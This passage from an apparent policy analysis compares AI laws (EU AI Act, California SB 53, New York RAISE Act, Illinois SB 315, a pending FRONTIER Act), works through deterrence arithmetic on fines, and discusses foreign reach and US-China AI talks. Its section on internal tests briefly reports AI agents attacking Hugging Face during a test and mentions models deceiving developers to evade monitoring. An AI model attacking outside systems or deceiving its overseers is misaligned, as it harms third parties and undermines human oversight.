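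If a federal minimum left stricter state laws in force, someone would have to decide which law is stricter. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but set lower fines than federal law. The state and the federal government could each claim that its rule is more protective, and a court might take years to decide.

| Law | Whom it binds | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
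| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Providers and deployers in listed fields | Usually the provider itself, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | The AI Office | The same |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
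| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | Attorney General, and an independent auditor from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | Nobody who does not volunteer | Verifiers certified by the state | None for staying out |
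| FRONTIER Act (pending) | The three tiers above | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### Guidance written for agents

The official documents that deal most directly with autonomous agents carry no penalties. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises firms to limit an agent's tools and access before launch, name the people accountable for it, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. It also warns about automation bias. The furniture maker could follow nearly all of this advice and would learn more from it about running a purchasing agent than from SB 53, but a competitor could ignore it without penalty.

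In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but cannot fine anyone, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters for enforcement because a victim cannot sue the owner of an agent that nobody can trace.

Voluntary standards can gain legal force. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to incorporate widely accepted national and industry practices into their frameworks, so developers could find a NIST standard hard to ignore. A court could also treat the standard as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case.

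### Whether the fines outweigh the gain

Suppose each firm in the two-firm example trains its own model and has a turnover of $500 million, just enough to fall under the state laws. Each gains $23 million a year by skipping governance, and officials detect one lapse in five. At one dollar to the euro, the maximum fines compare as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine, $ millions | Expected fine, $ millions | Detection needed to deter |
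|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 | 3 | None is enough |
| SB 53, one violation | 1 | 0.2 | None is enough |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, a later violation | 3 | 0.6 | None is enough |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | 365 | 73 | 6.3% |

The European fine would not deter this firm even if officials caught every lapse, because the fine is 15 million and the gain is 23 million. If officials catch one lapse in five, the expected fine at 3% of turnover exceeds the gain only when turnover is above about $3.8 billion.

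That figure probably makes the law look more effective than it is, since a larger firm is likely to gain more by not complying. In the example, the gain is 4.6% of turnover. If that percentage stays the same as the firm grows, a fine of 3% of turnover never outweighs the gain. With one lapse in five detected, the fine would have to be 23% of turnover to match it.

The state fines are too small to matter much unless prosecutors can win them for many violations. To reach the $115 million needed here, California's Attorney General would have to prove about 115 separate violations. New York or Illinois would have to prove about 40, if every violation after the first counted as a subsequent violation.

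A daily fine works much better. Skipping governance earns the firm about $63,000 a day, while the FRONTIER Act's fine would cost it an expected $200,000 a day, so the firm would comply however long it expected to get away with it. At this rate of detection, the fine stops deterring if the yearly gain exceeds $73 million, which is plausible for a laboratory that spends billions on development. The $200,000 figure also holds only if courts impose the maximum for every day of the lapse, and they may well not.

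The EU can also withdraw a model from the market, but if a quarter of the firm's $103 million in profit comes from Europe, the ban would have to last nearly four years to make up for the low fine. Customers would probably switch to another vendor long before then, so the threat may deter firms more than this calculation suggests, at least those with a large European business.

None of this shows that firms will ignore the laws. Investors could also sue a company that publishes a false safety framework, and the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers. But those deterrents depend on reputation and liability, and the laws were supposed to correct the limits of both.

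### Tests inside the developer

Most of the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of this general kind. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The attack injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also trigger a report, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, a threshold that is open to dispute.

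The FRONTIER Act drops the condition about injury. It would also require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The most valuable addition is the power to suspend internal use. However, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The July attack did far less harm than that, so officials might have been unable to stop it even if they had seen it coming.

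### Deployers and small developers

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't cover a deployer that builds on someone else's model, however capable its agents are. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate deployers, so a state legislature could still require inexpensive controls that make sense for any agent with wide access, such as secure logs and a way to stop the agent.

The thresholds for developers also have faults. The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would not face the audit. Officials could raise the Act's compute and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so equally dangerous models will fall below the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient.

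Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to govern. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties still apply to them, but their developer can't monitor or recall copies on other people's computers. A start-up can remove a model's safeguards for very little money. Under the Commission's guidelines, the start-up normally becomes responsible as a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The FRONTIER Act would treat the release of a model's weights as a substantial modification that needs a new risk assessment. This is the right time for an assessment because the developer loses control of the model once the weights are released.

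### Disclosure without a level of safety

A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a modest framework and following it. Breaking that framework is a violation, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague. Zvi observes that Anthropic has separate documents for California and for its own use, which fits this worry. Disclosure still helps buyers, journalists and later legislators, but it does not require anyone to run a monitor.

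Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents independent verification as the next step after disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting officials set minimum requirements for frameworks and by giving verifiers a standard for sufficient safety: a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This is a weak test. Suppose that a model brings $1 billion of benefits a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of a $6 billion loss. The benefits exceed the expected loss of $60 million, so the model passes, even if spending $20 million on governance could eliminate the risk. Under a better test, a model would fail if any further precaution would prevent more harm than it cost, as the $20 million would here. The Commerce Department might be able to fix some of this through its minimum requirements, but it would be simpler for Congress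 to change the definition.

### When a rule reaches foreign firms

A rule that applies only to firms based in a country gives their foreign rivals an advantage. If Firm A must govern and Firm B, which is abroad, may skip governance, A earns 53 and B earns 103. A might then move its work to B's country. A rule that covers every firm selling in the country avoids most of this problem. The AI Act does this by covering providers "irrespective of whether" they are established in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). New York likewise covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so a developer can't avoid the law just by moving its office to New Jersey.

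A foreign firm will comply if access to the market is worth more than the cost of complying. Suppose Firm B earns 103 by skipping governance everywhere and 80 by governing everywhere. If a country can reliably exclude B for skipping governance, B earns more by governing everywhere once that country supplies more than about 22% of its profit. If the country supplies only 10%, B earns more by leaving, and the country loses the product.

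B may also try to govern in only one market. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that strict European rules spread abroad when a company can't cheaply make a separate version for Europe. Testing and securing a model before release tends to benefit every customer, because the developer trains one model for all of them. But a vendor can provide human review of an agent's actions in France and omit it in Brazil.

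Evidence from environmental law suggests that firms rarely leave over rules like these. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed the research and found some short-run losses of trade, jobs and plants, mostly in polluting and energy-intensive industries, but these effects were small compared with those of other influences on where firms produce. Software is easier to move than a steel mill, though data centres and research teams take time to relocate.

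A government can't use market access to influence a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in the country, but the laboratory's agents can still break into computers there. Market access also gives the government little control over open-weight models, because a deployer can download one without buying anything. For those risks, the government needs either good defences or an agreement with the other country.

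### What the United States and China have agreed

In September the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the US statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

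Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said in one sentence that this covered "any military decisions" and in another that it covered major operations (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The difference is large because an army makes thousands of minor decisions for every major operation, and no written statement clarifies which scope is correct (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

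The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would require or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so the guardrails may be slight. Nothing the two governments have announced so far would require a company in either country to monitor a commercial agent.

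### Whether domestic rules should wait for global ones

Opponents of domestic rules argue that a country that restrains its own developers only hands the lead to a rival. Bessent makes a version of this argument when he says American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The two-firm example shows how much a country gives up by acting alone. If neither firm has governance and a country then requires it of Firm A, while Firm B stays free abroad, A's profit falls from 76 to 53 and external harm falls from 120 to 60. The country gains if more than about 38% of the harm A was causing fell on its own people, because A's lost profit of 23 is about 38% of the 60 in harm avoided. Below that share the country loses, though the world as a whole still gains. A country can therefore benefit, even without a treaty,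 from stopping its own firms' agents from defrauding its own citizens.

A country loses even less by acting alone when a measure barely slows its firms down. Spending caps and secure logs will not make the United States lose its lead. Bessent himself thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of advanced chips. If he is right, American developers can probably spend a few weeks on testing without falling behind, although the lead depends on more than chips.

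Domestic rules can also make a later international agreement easier to reach. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nine years before the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs internationally. American manufacturers that expected further restrictions at home had a reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors. AI companies under a domestic mandate would have the same reason. Governments also can't exchange best practices for testing models, or warn each other about incidents, unless their own developers test their models and report incidents.

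The argument for waiting is much stronger when applied to limits on the pace of development. A developer that has to wait 90 days before using each new model in its research gives a foreign competitor time to catch up. If the greatest danger is a catastrophe that any leading laboratory could cause, slowing only the domestic ones might just change which country causes it. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down somewhat, but the model describes three similar laboratories, and a government that thinks it is behind might speed up instead. A strict limit on pace therefore needs some assurance about foreign laboratories, which the dialogue with China might eventually help to provide, but a duty to monitor internal tests can be imposed without that assurance.
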